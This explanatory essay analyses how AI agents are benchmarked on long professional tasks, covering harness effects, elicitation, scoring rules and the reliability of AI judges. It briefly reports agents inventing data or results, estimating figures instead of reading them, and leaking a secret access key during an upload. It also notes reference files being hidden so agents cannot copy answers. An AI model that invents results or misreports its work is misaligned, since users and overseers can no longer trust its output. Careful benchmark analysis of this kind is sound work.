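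The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, cleared 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the ladders, even with feedback after a first failure and a chance to resubmit. A simple calculation casts doubt on the developers' view that such results are evidence that agents find sustained learning difficult. An agent with a 75% chance of passing any assignment it reaches, regardless of experience, would score about the same. It would finish 0.75⁵, or 23.7%, of the ladders. Since assignments it never reached count as failures, it would clear (0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ + 0.75⁵)/5, or 45.8%, of all assignments.

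The low totals could therefore come largely from the rule that one failure ends the run. A better measure of learning would compare an agent's success on the same late assignment with and without its earlier experience. The benchmark could support this comparison because a run can start at any level with the necessary files supplied.

### Separating the sources of difficulty

Expert-level tasks can be hard because they require specialist knowledge, involve many steps that depend on earlier ones, contain irrelevant or conflicting material, leave requirements unstated, or use unfamiliar software. Most combine several of these difficulties. Comparisons between tasks are most informative when the tasks differ mainly in one difficulty.

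Long tasks can be hard without any specialist knowledge. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 web tasks from everyday life, such as planning a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums with a real game at each. Looking up one game is easy, but the plan needs 30 dates in a workable order, with travel and places to stay. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested in April 2026, fully completed 44.5% of the tasks.

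Length makes a task harder because errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't undo its mistakes will finish a 30-step task 74% of the time, but a 318-step task only 4% of the time. The average number of actions was roughly 30 in the original OSWorld and 318 in Claude Opus 4.7's runs on *OSWorld 2.0*. The actual success rates were around 80% and 13.9%, so compounding errors could account for most of the drop even if the individual steps were no harder.

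Real agents can go back and correct mistakes, but they rarely do. On OSWorld 2.0, recovery and repair made up less than 7% of each model's activity. Specialist knowledge is probably not the main obstacle on that benchmark, since a small in-house team wrote about 90% of the tasks after learning the software from tutorials, documentation and practice.

The effect of expertise is hard to isolate because tasks that require it also tend to be long. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness passed 82% of an earlier Terminal-Bench but only 23.3% of the 105 tasks in Agents' Last Exam that run on Linux. The Agents' Last Exam tasks involve both more professional knowledge and longer sessions, so the gap can't be attributed to either alone.

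AA-Briefcase offers more direct evidence about the effect of irrelevant material. Artificial Analysis worked out the smallest number of files that an agent must read to pass each check. The stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that required nothing beyond the instructions, and about 40% of those that required five or more files. Scattered evidence makes tasks harder, although checks that draw on many files may also involve harder reasoning. But these models still failed nearly half the checks that required no files. Artificial Analysis found that weaker models more often overlooked relevant files or delivered unusable work, while stronger ones more often left some requirements unmet.

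Conflicting and missing information has a similar effect. In OSWorld 2.0, 39 of the 108 tasks contain stale or contradictory records, and 43 depend on facts that the agent must infer. The developers studied runs by three models to check whether each difficulty had caused the failure. They concluded that agents were weakest at recovering and keeping track of information that the instructions don't supply. The scores only partly support this, since Opus 4.7 averaged 46.2% on tasks that change while the agent works, slightly better than its 43.9% on tasks that need visual precision.

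### A correct answer that left out a deadline

The fairest way to test for unstated requirements is to use ones that a competent professional would notice. *DAYJOB* (2026), a family of benchmarks from Surge AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, includes 50 tax assignments published on 27 October. In one, a client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether closing its sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes.

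A US homeowner can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if she lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Those five years start in October 2021 for a sale in October 2026, and in January 2022 for a sale in January 2027. Anna lived there for more than two years of each period, so the agent was correct to tell her that both dates satisfy the rule.

But the five-year period moves forward with the date of the sale. If Anna sells at the end of August 2027, the period starts at the end of August 2022, only two years before she left. If she sells any later, she no longer meets the residence rule and could owe tax on the whole gain. At a federal rate of 15%, losing the full exclusion would cost her $37,500. Anna didn't know about this deadline, so she didn't ask about it.

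Surge AI ran the assignment five times with each of two models. OpenAI's Astra never identified the deadline, while Anthropic's Opus identified it every time. That difference is unlikely to be luck, but Surge AI chose the case as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of which model gives better tax advice overall. In another assignment, Opus 5.5 told a separating couple that they weren't legally married and based its retirement advice on that unverified assumption.

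A tax adviser who left out this warning would have served Anna badly, because property sales can fall through and the warning takes one sentence. This is true even though the agent answered her question and the later date still leaves her seven months to spare. But if graders reward warnings that nobody requested, there is a real risk that agents will learn to bury their answers in caveats.

Such omissions can fail an attempt, because it passes only if it satisfies at least 95% of the criteria. On a task with fewer than twenty criteria, a single miss fails the attempt. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 10.8%. The tax assignments also combine several kinds of difficulty. In one, a company that services silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but a log among the files shows its crews working in five states. The agent has to know that this can create tax obligations outside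 Alabama, and to doubt what the client says.

Ordinary computer tasks have unstated requirements too. In *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent can successfully upload a software project and in doing so publish a secret access key stored in one of the project's files. An employer wouldn't think to forbid this in the instructions.

### When agents avoid the software

Agents often avoid the unfamiliar software that would seem to make a task hard. In Agents' Last Exam, 34% of the public tasks name a graphical program as the main tool. Sun and colleagues found that agents made little use of the screen and mouse and tried to do the same work with commands and scripts. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct calls to other software. This approach worked well for tasks with structured data and less well when an important constraint appeared only on the screen.

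A task can also be difficult in a familiar program. Another Agents' Last Exam task requires the agent to rig and animate a figure in Blender so that its movements match a reference. In a sample run, the agent delivered both required files, but its preview lasted about 4 seconds, compared with about 13.6 for the reference. The agent could operate Blender well enough to produce an animation, but it kept the figure's surface from distorting by reducing the movements it was supposed to match. The run scored 0.43.

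### Why one agent failed

Sun's team also examined failures more systematically in one configuration, Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness, on the public tasks of Agents' Last Exam. That configuration had a full pass rate of 13.2% in June 2026.

Language models diagnosed the failures in two stages. For each failed task, OpenAI's Codex read a log of the agent's actions and the scoring output, then wrote a report on what the agent had done right and wrong, with evidence for each claim. To limit cost, the researchers told Codex not to read the full transcript. GPT-4o then assigned each report to a category. After the researchers excluded runs that had hit time or resource limits, the remaining failures divided as follows.

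| Type of failure | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 47% | Wrong strategy (30%); stopping early or leaving out deliverables (17%) |
| Understanding | 31% | Missing domain knowledge (25%); invented data or results (6%) |
| Execution | 22% | Wrong output format (10%); bugs (8%); trouble with graphical software (4%) |

Approach and understanding together account for 78% of the failures. The figures don't support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that domain knowledge is the main bottleneck. Missing domain knowledge explains only 25%, even though GPT-4o was instructed to choose that category whenever an expert would have avoided the mistake, which could cover many mistakes. The researchers define an approach failure as one in which the agent understood the field but chose the wrong plan. Better knowledge of the profession wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from ignoring an instruction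 or giving up early.

The small share of failures attributed to graphical software may also be misleading, because an agent that avoids graphical programs will rarely fail while using one. If it uses a poor substitute instead, the failure may be listed in the table as a wrong strategy.

The percentages are uncertain because the description of the method mentions no human check of the labels. They depend on the harness as well as the model. Opus 4.7 had a full pass rate of 20.4% on the same tasks in Cursor, another coding product, so some of its failures in Claude Code can't be due to gaps in the model's knowledge.

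The scores by domain are also hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both averaged about 50% to 55% in business and law, between their high scores in computational mathematics and their low ones in education. Sun's team suggest that models are less capable in some domains and that developers give them more practice with tools in fields close to programming. This is plausible and would explain why models from two companies have such similar scores across domains. But the education tasks may simply be harder, or their graders stricter.

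In 2026 the leading models did far better on legal work in Agents' Last Exam and APEX-Agents than in GDPx, which shows how much the choice of tasks and scoring can matter.

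## The tools, software and limits given to the agent

Two teams can run the same model on the same tasks and get very different scores, because each team chooses the harness, computer, applications and time limit. Any of these choices can make a task easier or harder.

### A run from start to finish

Each task in Agents' Last Exam comes with a program that controls the run, according to Sun and colleagues. The program first specifies the task and the kind of computer it needs. The default is a rented Google Cloud machine with four virtual processors and 16 GB of memory, and jobs such as 3D rendering also get a graphics processor. The program then copies the input files onto the machine and opens the required software, so every agent starts from the same point.

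In the machining task, for example, the agent starts with a blank project in PowerMill, an application that plans the path of a cutting tool. One of the machine's four folders is hidden from the agent because it holds a 3D model of the correctly machined part, which the agent could copy. Most of the scoring programs give a zero if a reference file is missing. This prevents a faulty set-up from inflating a score, but a developer's mistake can then count as the agent's failure.

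The agent receives the task description and practical details, such as where the files are, and begins its loop of actions and observations. For graphical software, Sun's team supplied 14 tools for actions such as clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and taking screenshots. If a model can't process images, a second model operates the screen for it.

The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches the five-hour limit. At the limit, the harness stops the agent, and the scoring program marks whatever is in the output folder. In the June 2026 results, 3.8% of runs reached the limit. They averaged 20.7 points out of 100, compared with 33.2 for the others. Task difficulty may explain the gap, because agents ran out of time most often on the hardest tier. The limit had little effect on the overall average, which would have risen by only about 3 points even if every interrupted run had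 earned full credit.

### The parts of a harness

The main harnesses have come to resemble one another. Sun and colleagues describe a structure shared by Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. The harness starts each run by assembling a system prompt, a long set of standing instructions that covers the model's role, how to use each tool, the kind of machine the model is working on and the rules it must follow. The prompt may also include notes from earlier sessions and guides to particular kinds of work.

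The harness also supplies the tools, which typically read and edit files, run commands and search the web. Some harnesses let the model start sub-agents, separate sessions that each handle part of the job and report back with a summary. A sub-agent might search a large archive so the main session doesn't fill up with irrelevant documents.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and several hours of commands, files and screenshots can exceed it. The harness therefore shortens the record in three stages. It first clears old tool results, such as the contents of a file the agent read long ago. If the record is still too long, a language model summarises the older parts. As a last resort, the harness cuts whatever exceeds the fixed limit, which might be 400,000 or a million tokens.

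Compression can cause mistakes that look like carelessness. If an agent reads early on that a client wants all figures in thousands of euros, but the summary leaves this out, the finished spreadsheet may use the wrong units even though the model had understood the request.

A more elaborate harness isn't necessarily better. Sun's team built a simplified version of OpenClaw, called ALE-Claw, without the scheduled prompts, messaging channels, skills and plug-ins that a personal assistant needs. This shortened the system prompt by about 65%. Huang and Sun (2026) report in *Does the Harness Matter?* that ALE-Claw was about as accurate as OpenClaw, cost 41% less and took 60% less time. They also compared five harnesses running GPT-5.5 and found that those with more tools did no better.

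### One model, two scores

The clearest recent evidence that a harness can change a score comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on abstract puzzles rather than professional work. The puzzles are simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Scores compare the number of actions the model used with a human baseline, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that the model solved 60% of the games.

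ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, gives two headline results for the same model, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

The two headline results come from different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. The full results allow a fairer comparison.

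| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the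 model produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an interest in showing that the official harness understated its model's ability. But ARC Prize, a nonprofit, then found an even larger gap with Astra in its own tests. In both cases the better harness changed two things at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

The table also suggests that extra reasoning can partly make up for poor memory. With the Standard harness, Astra gained 24 points between medium and maximum effort, perhaps because it could better reconstruct what it had lost. With the Provider Adapter it gained almost nothing, though its scores were already too close to 100% to rise much.

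Office agents face the same problem on long jobs, but it may affect them much less because they can usually reopen a file to find a figure they have forgotten. A player in an unexplained game has to rediscover any rule it forgets.

### Does the model matter more than the harness?

Sun and colleagues ran 14 models in the OpenClaw harness on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. Full pass rates ranged from 4.3% for Grok 4.3 to 21.1% for GPT-5.5. They also ran some models in several harnesses.

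| Harness | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 24.0% | – | 7.2% |
| ALE-Claw | 23.0% | 18.4% | 11.8% |
| OpenClaw | 21.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Cursor | 20.7% | 20.4% | – |
| Droid | 19.1% | 12.8% | – |
| Claude Code | – | 13.2% | – |
| Spread | 4.9 points | 7.6 points | 13.3 points |

Sun's team conclude from results like these that the choice of model matters roughly three times as much as the choice of harness. They compare a spread of 16.8 points across models with spreads across harnesses of 4.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 points for Opus 4.7. They calculate the Opus 4.7 spread from three of its five harnesses.

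The comparison overstates how much the model matters relative to the harness in two ways. First, the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of things compared, so it will usually be larger for 14 models than for five harnesses, even if harnesses vary just as much. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, largely avoids this problem. It is 4.9 points across the models, 1.9 across harnesses for GPT-5.5 and 3.3 across harnesses for Opus 4.7. By this measure, the model matters about 2.5 times as much as the harness for GPT-5.5 and about 1.5 times as much for Opus 4.7.

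Second, the calculation leaves out GPT-5.4, whose standard deviation across harnesses is 6.8 points, higher than the figure for models. Its 7.2% in Codex may come from a faulty run, since the archived ranking on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page no longer includes it. But GPT-5.4 also did far worse in ALE-Claw than in OpenClaw, the harness Sun's team derived ALE-Claw from, and that result is still in the ranking.

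GPT-5.4 even changes places with Opus 4.7. It leads by 5.4 points in OpenClaw and trails by 6.6 in ALE-Claw, so neither harness alone can establish which model is better. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, propose a way to measure this kind of effect. They divide the variance of the scores, which is the square of the standard deviation, into three parts:

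*total variance = variance between models + variance between harnesses + interaction*

Three models in the table have scores for both OpenClaw and ALE-Claw. The total variance of those six scores is 14.5, of which 7.0 is between models, 0.3 is between harnesses and 7.2 is from interaction, meaning how well a particular model suits a particular harness. Neither harness is much better on average, but the pairing of model and harness affects these scores about as much as the choice of model.

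Six scores are very little evidence, and this calculation counts run-to-run luck as interaction. The result also depends heavily on GPT-5.4. Without it, differences between the two remaining models account for about 80% of the variance, and the interaction almost disappears. Sun's ratio therefore fairly describes some models in well-built harnesses but isn't a general rule.

Zhang's team argue that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models, which is nearly the opposite of Sun's conclusion. Their best example is from SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the same standard harness, but Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when it ran in Claude Code instead.

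Much of the disagreement is about which models and harnesses to compare. The 14 models in OpenClaw include several weak ones. Its strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) are only 7 points apart, which is similar to the spread across harnesses for Opus 4.7. Zhang's team include some harnesses that were poorly suited to the work. They cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of programming tasks in a harness built for programming and 34% in a general-purpose one, which few programmers would choose.

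Other studies of programming agents also give mixed results on how much the harness matters. *How good is your harness?*, a conference paper on Terminal-Bench 2.0, finds that picking the best harness improves scores about as much as picking the best model. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev tested two models in three open-source harnesses. The same model's scores differed by at most 8 points, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

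Newer results from Agents' Last Exam suggest that strong models can work well in harnesses made by other companies. In November 2026, MiniMax M3.1 Flash passed 29.5% of tasks in both Codex and Claude Code, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page. On the benchmark's earlier version, Kimi K3 scored 28.3% in its developer's harness and 27.0% in Claude Code. Differences of several points between good harnesses are still common, and they can change the ranking of closely matched models.

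Even these comparisons don't completely isolate the harness. In Snorkel AI's archived ranking, GPT-5.5 ran at medium effort in Cursor but at high effort in ALE-Claw, OpenClaw and Droid, so some of the apparent harness effect could come from the effort setting.

### Scores that understate ability

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can on a test. It includes choosing the harness, instructions, software, reasoning effort and time limit. If developers do it poorly, a low score may be due more to the test conditions than to the model's ability.

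Brand and Burnham suspected this of two major benchmarks in February 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, the one-hour limit and sparse software of the early runs were not the only problems. The desktop ran Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so agents had to use less capable substitutes such as GIMP and FreeCAD. In the command-line harness, agents relied on Google's Veo 3 for video. Veo often garbled text, so an agent could plan a good advertisement and still fail because the product's name was misspelled.

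The developers added software and extended the time limit before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, but it still scored only about 4%. The original conditions were therefore probably not the main reason for the low scores, although testing this properly would require running the same model under both sets of conditions.

Brand and Burnham were concerned that the APEX-Agents harness offered too many tools. The agent had 79 and had to manage which ones were active. Many were wrappers around well-known Python packages for editing Word documents and presentations. Models have been trained on a lot of code that uses those packages, so they might do better writing such code directly than learning a new set of commands. Brand and Burnham expected a programming harness such as Claude Code to get higher scores.

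They didn't test this, but a case cited by Zhang and colleagues makes it plausible. At the software company Vercel, an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after developers cut its tools from 15 to two. One company's example can't show how much APEX-Agents scores would change.

Effort settings and limits also affect results. On OSWorld 2.0, where agents could take up to 500 steps, Claude Opus 5 completed 44.3% of tasks at maximum effort and 36.9% at high effort, according to figures Snorkel AI published in November 2026. Terminal-Bench (2025) rejected a submission that would have ranked first because the team behind it had changed the time limits. Terminal-Bench's developers compared the change to giving one student extra time on an exam.

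Budgets can limit a test too, if the testers enforce them. ARC Prize's policy sets a maximum of $10,000 per run, but its Standard run of Astra at maximum effort cost $26,098. If ARC Prize had stopped that run at $10,000, the published score might have been much lower.

A high score, if the agent earns it honestly, shows that the model can do the work under at least one set of conditions. A low score is harder to interpret because the model might succeed under better conditions.

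### A common harness or each developer's own

When models are compared in the same harness, differences in tools, instructions and limits can't explain differences in their scores. A developer with more money or a better engineering team also can't gain an advantage by tuning its harness to the test. ARC Prize similarly says it uses a simple Standard harness because it wants the same procedure for every test-taker, human or AI.

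But identical software doesn't always create equal conditions. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a conversation, so a harness that discards it puts them at a disadvantage. Human players of ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, remember why they made their last move. A shared harness also reflects its designers' choices, and GPT-5.4's results in OpenClaw and ALE-Claw show how much a model's rank can depend on those choices.

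The alternative is to test each model in the harness its developer recommends. OpenAI argues that evaluations should use the same settings as its products because those settings match real use. Developers also improve models and harnesses together. For example, OpenAI updated Codex when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A company that plans to buy Codex has little use for a score from another harness.

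The developer's own harness isn't always the best one, though. Opus 4.7 did better in Cursor than in Anthropic's Claude Code. Different harnesses also make it hard to explain why one system beat another. Brand and Burnham note that in the original GDPval tests, OpenAI's models had web search and a code interpreter, while Claude models ran through Anthropic's website. Some of the difference between the two companies' scores could therefore come from their products rather than their models. Artificial Analysis later ran its own version of the test using the same harness for all models.

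The better choice depends on what the reader needs to decide. A company choosing a model for an agent it is building should look for results from a common harness, ideally one similar to its own. A company buying a finished product should look for results from that product. To find out what a model can do at all, researchers should try several harnesses and give particular weight to the best result obtained without cheating.

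Some benchmarks now publish results for more than one harness. ARC Prize reports results from its two harnesses separately because they "answer different evaluation questions". InternLM, which publishes the agent benchmark WildClawBench, ranks models in OpenClaw and separately compares four harnesses with the same model. Zhang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks disclose the harness and either use a single specified one or test every model with every harness. Testing every combination is expensive on long tasks, but even two or three harnesses would reveal cases like GPT-5.4's.

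Without such a grid, close results don't show which model is better. On 23 November 2026, the top four entries on version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam were Gemini 4 Carbon in ALE-Claw, Kimi 3.1 Pro in Kimi Code, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Their scores ranged from 42.6% to 45.9%, a gap of 3.3 points. GPT-5.5's scores in Codex and Droid differed by more than that, so a change of harness could plausibly reorder all four.

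## Grading by program, rubric and AI judge

An agent may produce a spreadsheet, a 3D model, a changed customer database or a ten-page memo, and the benchmark's developers have to score it. If someone can write down the right answer in advance, a program can grade the work. For memos and other open-ended work, experts usually write a rubric, a list of specific criteria, and an AI judge decides which criteria the work meets.

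### What a program can check

The simplest check compares the agent's answer with a stored one. In a cybersecurity task from Agents' Last Exam, the agent must recover a secret string from a puzzle program. The grading script converts the agent's answer into a hash, a short code that is practically unique to each text, and compares it with the hash of the correct string.

Programs that grade numerical answers need to allow some tolerance, because two sound calculations can differ slightly. Sun and colleagues describe a task in which the agent simulates molten plastic filling a mould, then reports the pressures, clamping force, cycle time and weight. Each figure must be within 1% of a hidden reference value. In a sample run, Claude Opus 4.7 set up the simulation properly but estimated some of the figures instead of reading them from finished results, and it scored 0.48. The estimates might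 have passed under a much looser tolerance.

For software, the grading program runs the agent's code on test inputs, preferably ones the agent hasn't seen. For a physical shape, it samples thousands of points on the surface and measures how far each lies from the reference. For a change to a system, such as a calendar or a customer database, it examines the system's final state. Artificial Analysis runs one such test, AutomationBench-AA, with 657 tasks in which agents automate work across online business applications. An agent earns credit for completing a task's objectives but gets none for that task if it violates a guardrail, a rule about what it must not do.

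Sun's team use programs wherever they can, and reject any proposed task that could be scored only by asking a model whether the result looks right. They argue that AI judges change from one release to the next, which could change the ranking even if the agents stayed the same. They also think broad questions are too imprecise to distinguish correct work from nearly correct work. Anyone who has saved the agent's files can rerun a program without paying for a model. Code alone scores 93.2% of the workflows in the public part of the benchmark.

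The other 6.8% mostly involve images or video. For these, Sun's team asks an AI judge narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a remade game has the same map layout as the original, and code combines the answers into a score.

### Gate and score

The most common scoring rule in Agents' Last Exam has two stages. The program first checks one or more required conditions, called gates. If any gate fails, the score *S* is 0. Otherwise, *S* equals a quality measure *Q* between 0 and 1.

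In the machining task, the gate is that the cutting tool must not collide with anything or gouge the part. The quality measure is

*Q* = 0.70 × *a* + 0.30 × *b*

where *a* is the share of surface points within 0.3 millimetres of the reference and *b* is the share within 2 millimetres. The table applies the rule to three invented results.

| Agent | Collision? | Within 0.3 mm | Within 2 mm | *Q* | *S* |
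|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 98% | 100% | 0.986 | 0 |
| B | No | 60% | 90% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| C | No | 0% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Agent A made by far the best part, at least in simulation, but it scores 0 because the tool hits something while moving between two cuts. The zero is reasonable, since a real collision could wreck the part or damage the machine, but it doesn't show how close the agent came. A human programmer might need only a few minutes to reroute the tool, whereas Agent B's part may need to be planned again from the start.

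Agent C shows the opposite problem. Its whole surface is off by 0.3 to 2 millimetres, enough to scrap many machined parts, yet it still scores 0.30. A benchmark's mean score can therefore include credit for unusable work, which is one reason to look at the full pass rate as well.

Gates can also require things the client wouldn't need. One task asks the agent to turn a recording into an orchestral score and deliver the printed score, a MIDI file and a screenshot of the music-notation software. If any is missing, the agent gets 0. Otherwise, the grading program compares pitch, rhythm, dynamics, instruments and layout. The screenshot helps show that the agent used the notation software, but a conductor wouldn't need it. Agents often avoid graphical software, so a rule like this could fail one that transcribed the music perfectly without it.

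### How experts write a rubric

Many professional deliverables have no single correct version. Two good analysts can write different reports on the same company, so the grader needs a list of what any good report must contain.

*Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the technology company ByteDance produced such lists for 1,346 tasks in fields including finance, law, education and medicine. A language model first drafted criteria from the task and an expert's reference answer. Experts then rewrote the drafts, usually into 15 to 40 criteria per task. Each criterion had to cover a single requirement, specify exactly what the answer should contain, and be clearly true or false of any answer. At least one other expert in the field reviewed every list, and senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks.

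One finance task is to compare two defence companies, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. A criterion under these rules could require the correct ratio of new orders to sales for Lockheed Martin in 2023. "Shows a good understanding of the defence industry" would not qualify, because two graders could disagree about the same report.

Experts also give each criterion a weight from 1 to 10. The score is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria:

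*S* = Σ*wᵢxᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *xᵢ* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a report is graded on four criteria with weights of 10, 6, 2 and 2, and the agent misses only the first. It scores 10/20, or 50%. Weights therefore keep correct formatting from making up for a wrong main conclusion, but they depend on one expert's view of what matters.

Writing rubrics is slow and requires experts who are hard to recruit. *ProfBench* (2025) gives this as the reason expert-written rubric sets tend to be small. Its own set has 80 professional tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting.

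### All-pass and partial credit

Developers can turn the same verdicts on individual criteria into a score in two ways. Partial-credit scoring gives the agent the share of criteria it met, with or without weights. All-pass scoring gives full credit if the agent met every criterion and zero otherwise.

Partial-credit and all-pass scores can differ widely. If an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria, its expected partial-credit score is 95%, but it will meet all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per criterion, it would meet all ten about 90% of the time. A four-point gain in the partial-credit score would therefore correspond to a gain of about 30 points under all-pass scoring.

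In practice, the criteria within a task are far from independent. Jang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 met an average of 68.9% of the criteria on the web tasks in Odysseys. With about six independent criteria per task, it would have met all of them on only about 10% of tasks. It actually did so on 44.5%, because its failures were concentrated in some tasks. Readers therefore can't work out the share of tasks completed from the average share of criteria met, or the reverse, so a benchmark should publish both.

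The choice between full pass rate and mean score can change which agent ranks first. On the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness earned full credit on 38.1% of tasks and had a mean score of 64.7%. In the ALE-Claw harness, the same model had a lower full pass rate, 32.8%, but a slightly higher mean score, 67.4%. The difference in mean scores is small enough to be chance, but the two measures still don't support the same ranking.

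All-pass scoring is the better guide if nobody will check the work before using it. Artificial Analysis uses it for GDP.pdf, a set of 100 questions about long documents, where an answer with one wrong figure may be worse than no answer. Partial credit is more informative if a professional will finish the job, or if researchers want to see progress on tasks that no agent can yet complete.

### What an AI judge can see

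A person takes hours to apply a long rubric. An AI judge is faster, but its accuracy depends partly on how the work is presented to it.

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, November 2026) tested four judging systems on one agent's attempt at each of 24 investment-banking tasks. The rubrics had a median of 104 criteria. Two practising bankers independently marked every criterion as met or unmet, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. This produced 2,464 expert verdicts.

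The judging systems differed in how they examined the work. AutoRubric read the log of the agent's actions but did not open the finished files. Archipelago, which Mercor released with APEX-Agents, extracted the contents of the changed files and gave them to a language model as text. Agent-as-a-Judge opened files by following a fixed procedure. Gandalf, which Dücker's team built, was a full agent that chose which files to open and what to calculate for each criterion. The table gives the share of wrong verdicts for the three most accurate systems.

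| What the criterion checks | Gandalf | Archipelago | AutoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A figure matches its source | 4.8% | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| Required sections and files are present | 4.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| A calculated figure is correct | 7.0% | 9.0% | 11.8% |
| The accounting follows convention | 10.9% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Values agree across sheets or files | 15.4% | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| Fonts, colours and layout are right | 16.1% | 16.2% | 17.0% |
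| All criteria | 9.2% | 10.3% | 11.1% |

Agent-as-a-Judge was wrong on 18.5% of criteria. The other three systems had surprisingly similar error rates, given that one of them couldn't open the files. Dücker and colleagues note that the log records much of what the agent wrote. All four systems were wrong more often than their own average when they judged appearance or traced values from one file to another.

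Archipelago's error rate rose to 21.8% on a second set of tasks, which involved sending messages and managing calendars, compared with 5.3% for Gandalf. Extracted text shows what is in a document but may not show whether an email was sent. Dücker's team had an interest in Gandalf's success, and others can't check this result because the team hasn't released the second set. They have published the banking data and the code.

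### Measuring agreement with experts

Raw agreement can make a poor judge look good. In the banking set, the experts found that the work met 66.3% of the criteria, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with them 66.3% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of cases in which two graders agree, and *pₑ* is the share in which they would agree by chance if each kept their own mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

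The two bankers agreed on 92.1% of criteria. If each marked 66.3% of them as met, they would agree by chance on 0.663² + 0.337², or 55.3%. That gives a κ of (0.921 − 0.553)/(1 − 0.553), or 0.82, which matches the published figure. The judge that marks everything as met gets a κ of 0.

*DeepSurvey* (2026), which presents a system for writing literature surveys, checks κ, a measure of agreement between graders, by comparing an expert with a random grader. Their κ was almost exactly 0, compared with 0.65 for an expert and an AI judge and 0.70 for two experts.

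Odysseys (Jang et al.) uses κ to compare ways of judging the same work. People labeled 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, criterion by criterion. One AI judge gave a single verdict on each run, and another judged each criterion separately. The table also includes the chance agreement implied by the published figures.

| Method | Agreement with people | Implied chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 75.2% | 50% | 0.51 |
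| Each criterion on its own | 92.3% | 64% | 0.79 |
| Whole task, passed if every criterion is met | 92.6% | 51% | 0.85 |

Grading by separate criteria identified 97% of the runs that people considered successful, compared with only about 70% for the overall judge. The overall judge also ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 above GPT-5.4, whereas the all-pass scores put GPT-5.4 ahead.

The whole-task verdicts have a higher κ than the criterion verdicts but are hardly more accurate. κ is lower when chance agreement is high, as it was for the criteria, because most of them were met. Whole tasks split more evenly between passes and failures. Comparisons of κ between benchmarks can mislead for the same reason. The labels cover only one model, so they don't show whether the judge is equally accurate on weaker agents.

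AI judges may be least reliable when grading the best work. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that two AI judges agreed on 78.5% of criteria across three research systems, with a κ (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.53. κ was 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.40 for the top-ranked one. Judges can easily agree on obvious failures, but accuracy matters most for ranking the systems at the top of a leaderboard.

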